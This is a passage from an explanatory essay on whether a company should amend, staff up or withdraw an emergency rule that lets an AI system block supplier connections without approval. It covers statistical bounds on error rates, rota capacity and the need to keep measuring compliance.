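Amending the rule makes sense if the reviews show that approval added nothing. The company should require the same evidence it would want for a new rule, not just a record without accidents. Six uses without an accident are compatible with an accident rate as high as 39% per use, by the same 95% method as before. Individual actions can provide more information. Suppose the AI system blocked suppliers' connections 1,500 times during those six uses, and engineers later judged every block correct. Dividing 3 by 1,500 gives an upper bound of 0.2% on the rate of wrong blocks.

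This bound assumes that the actions are independent. But an AI system that misunderstood one attack could repeat the mistake hundreds of times. The company should also test the step on a copy of the network, using attacks unlike those it has already seen. It should record what prompted the change, as AI developers should when they revise their safety policies.

The engineers who work under the rule should help rewrite it. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule or working safely?*, recommend that organizations continually monitor and adapt their rules in discussion with the people who have to follow them. They offered this as a framework still to be tested, but the engineers are likely to know which approvals cause delay. The utilities accepted the old rule, so the company should also tell them before the new one takes effect.

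If the rule is sound but too few people are available to follow it, the company should add capacity, and the log can show where it is needed. Suppose five of the six uses began between 6 p.m. on Friday and 6 a.m. on Monday. That period covers 60 of the week's 168 hours, so if emergencies started at random times, the chance of at least five of the six falling within it would be about 2.4%. Attackers may prefer weekends, or duty officers may approve exceptions more readily when few engineers are working. In either case, a larger weekend rota would reduce the need for the exception.

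Withdrawal is the best choice if reviewers keep finding that uses did not meet the trigger, or if the AI system's mistakes are too dangerous. The company can withdraw one permission at a time, perhaps starting with software changes. It should change the written policy and also stop the server from issuing the credentials, so that nobody can carry on out of habit. It also needs to make sure engineers can handle the extra approvals, or staff may look for a workaround.

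Whichever option the company chooses, it should keep measuring what people do. After the Bedford crash, the share of business flights with no valid control check fell to 0.91% in October 2014. By the end of 2015 it had returned to 2.03%, the average for the whole study. If the company had a similar relapse, an auditor who checked only the first five months would report that the rule had been restored.
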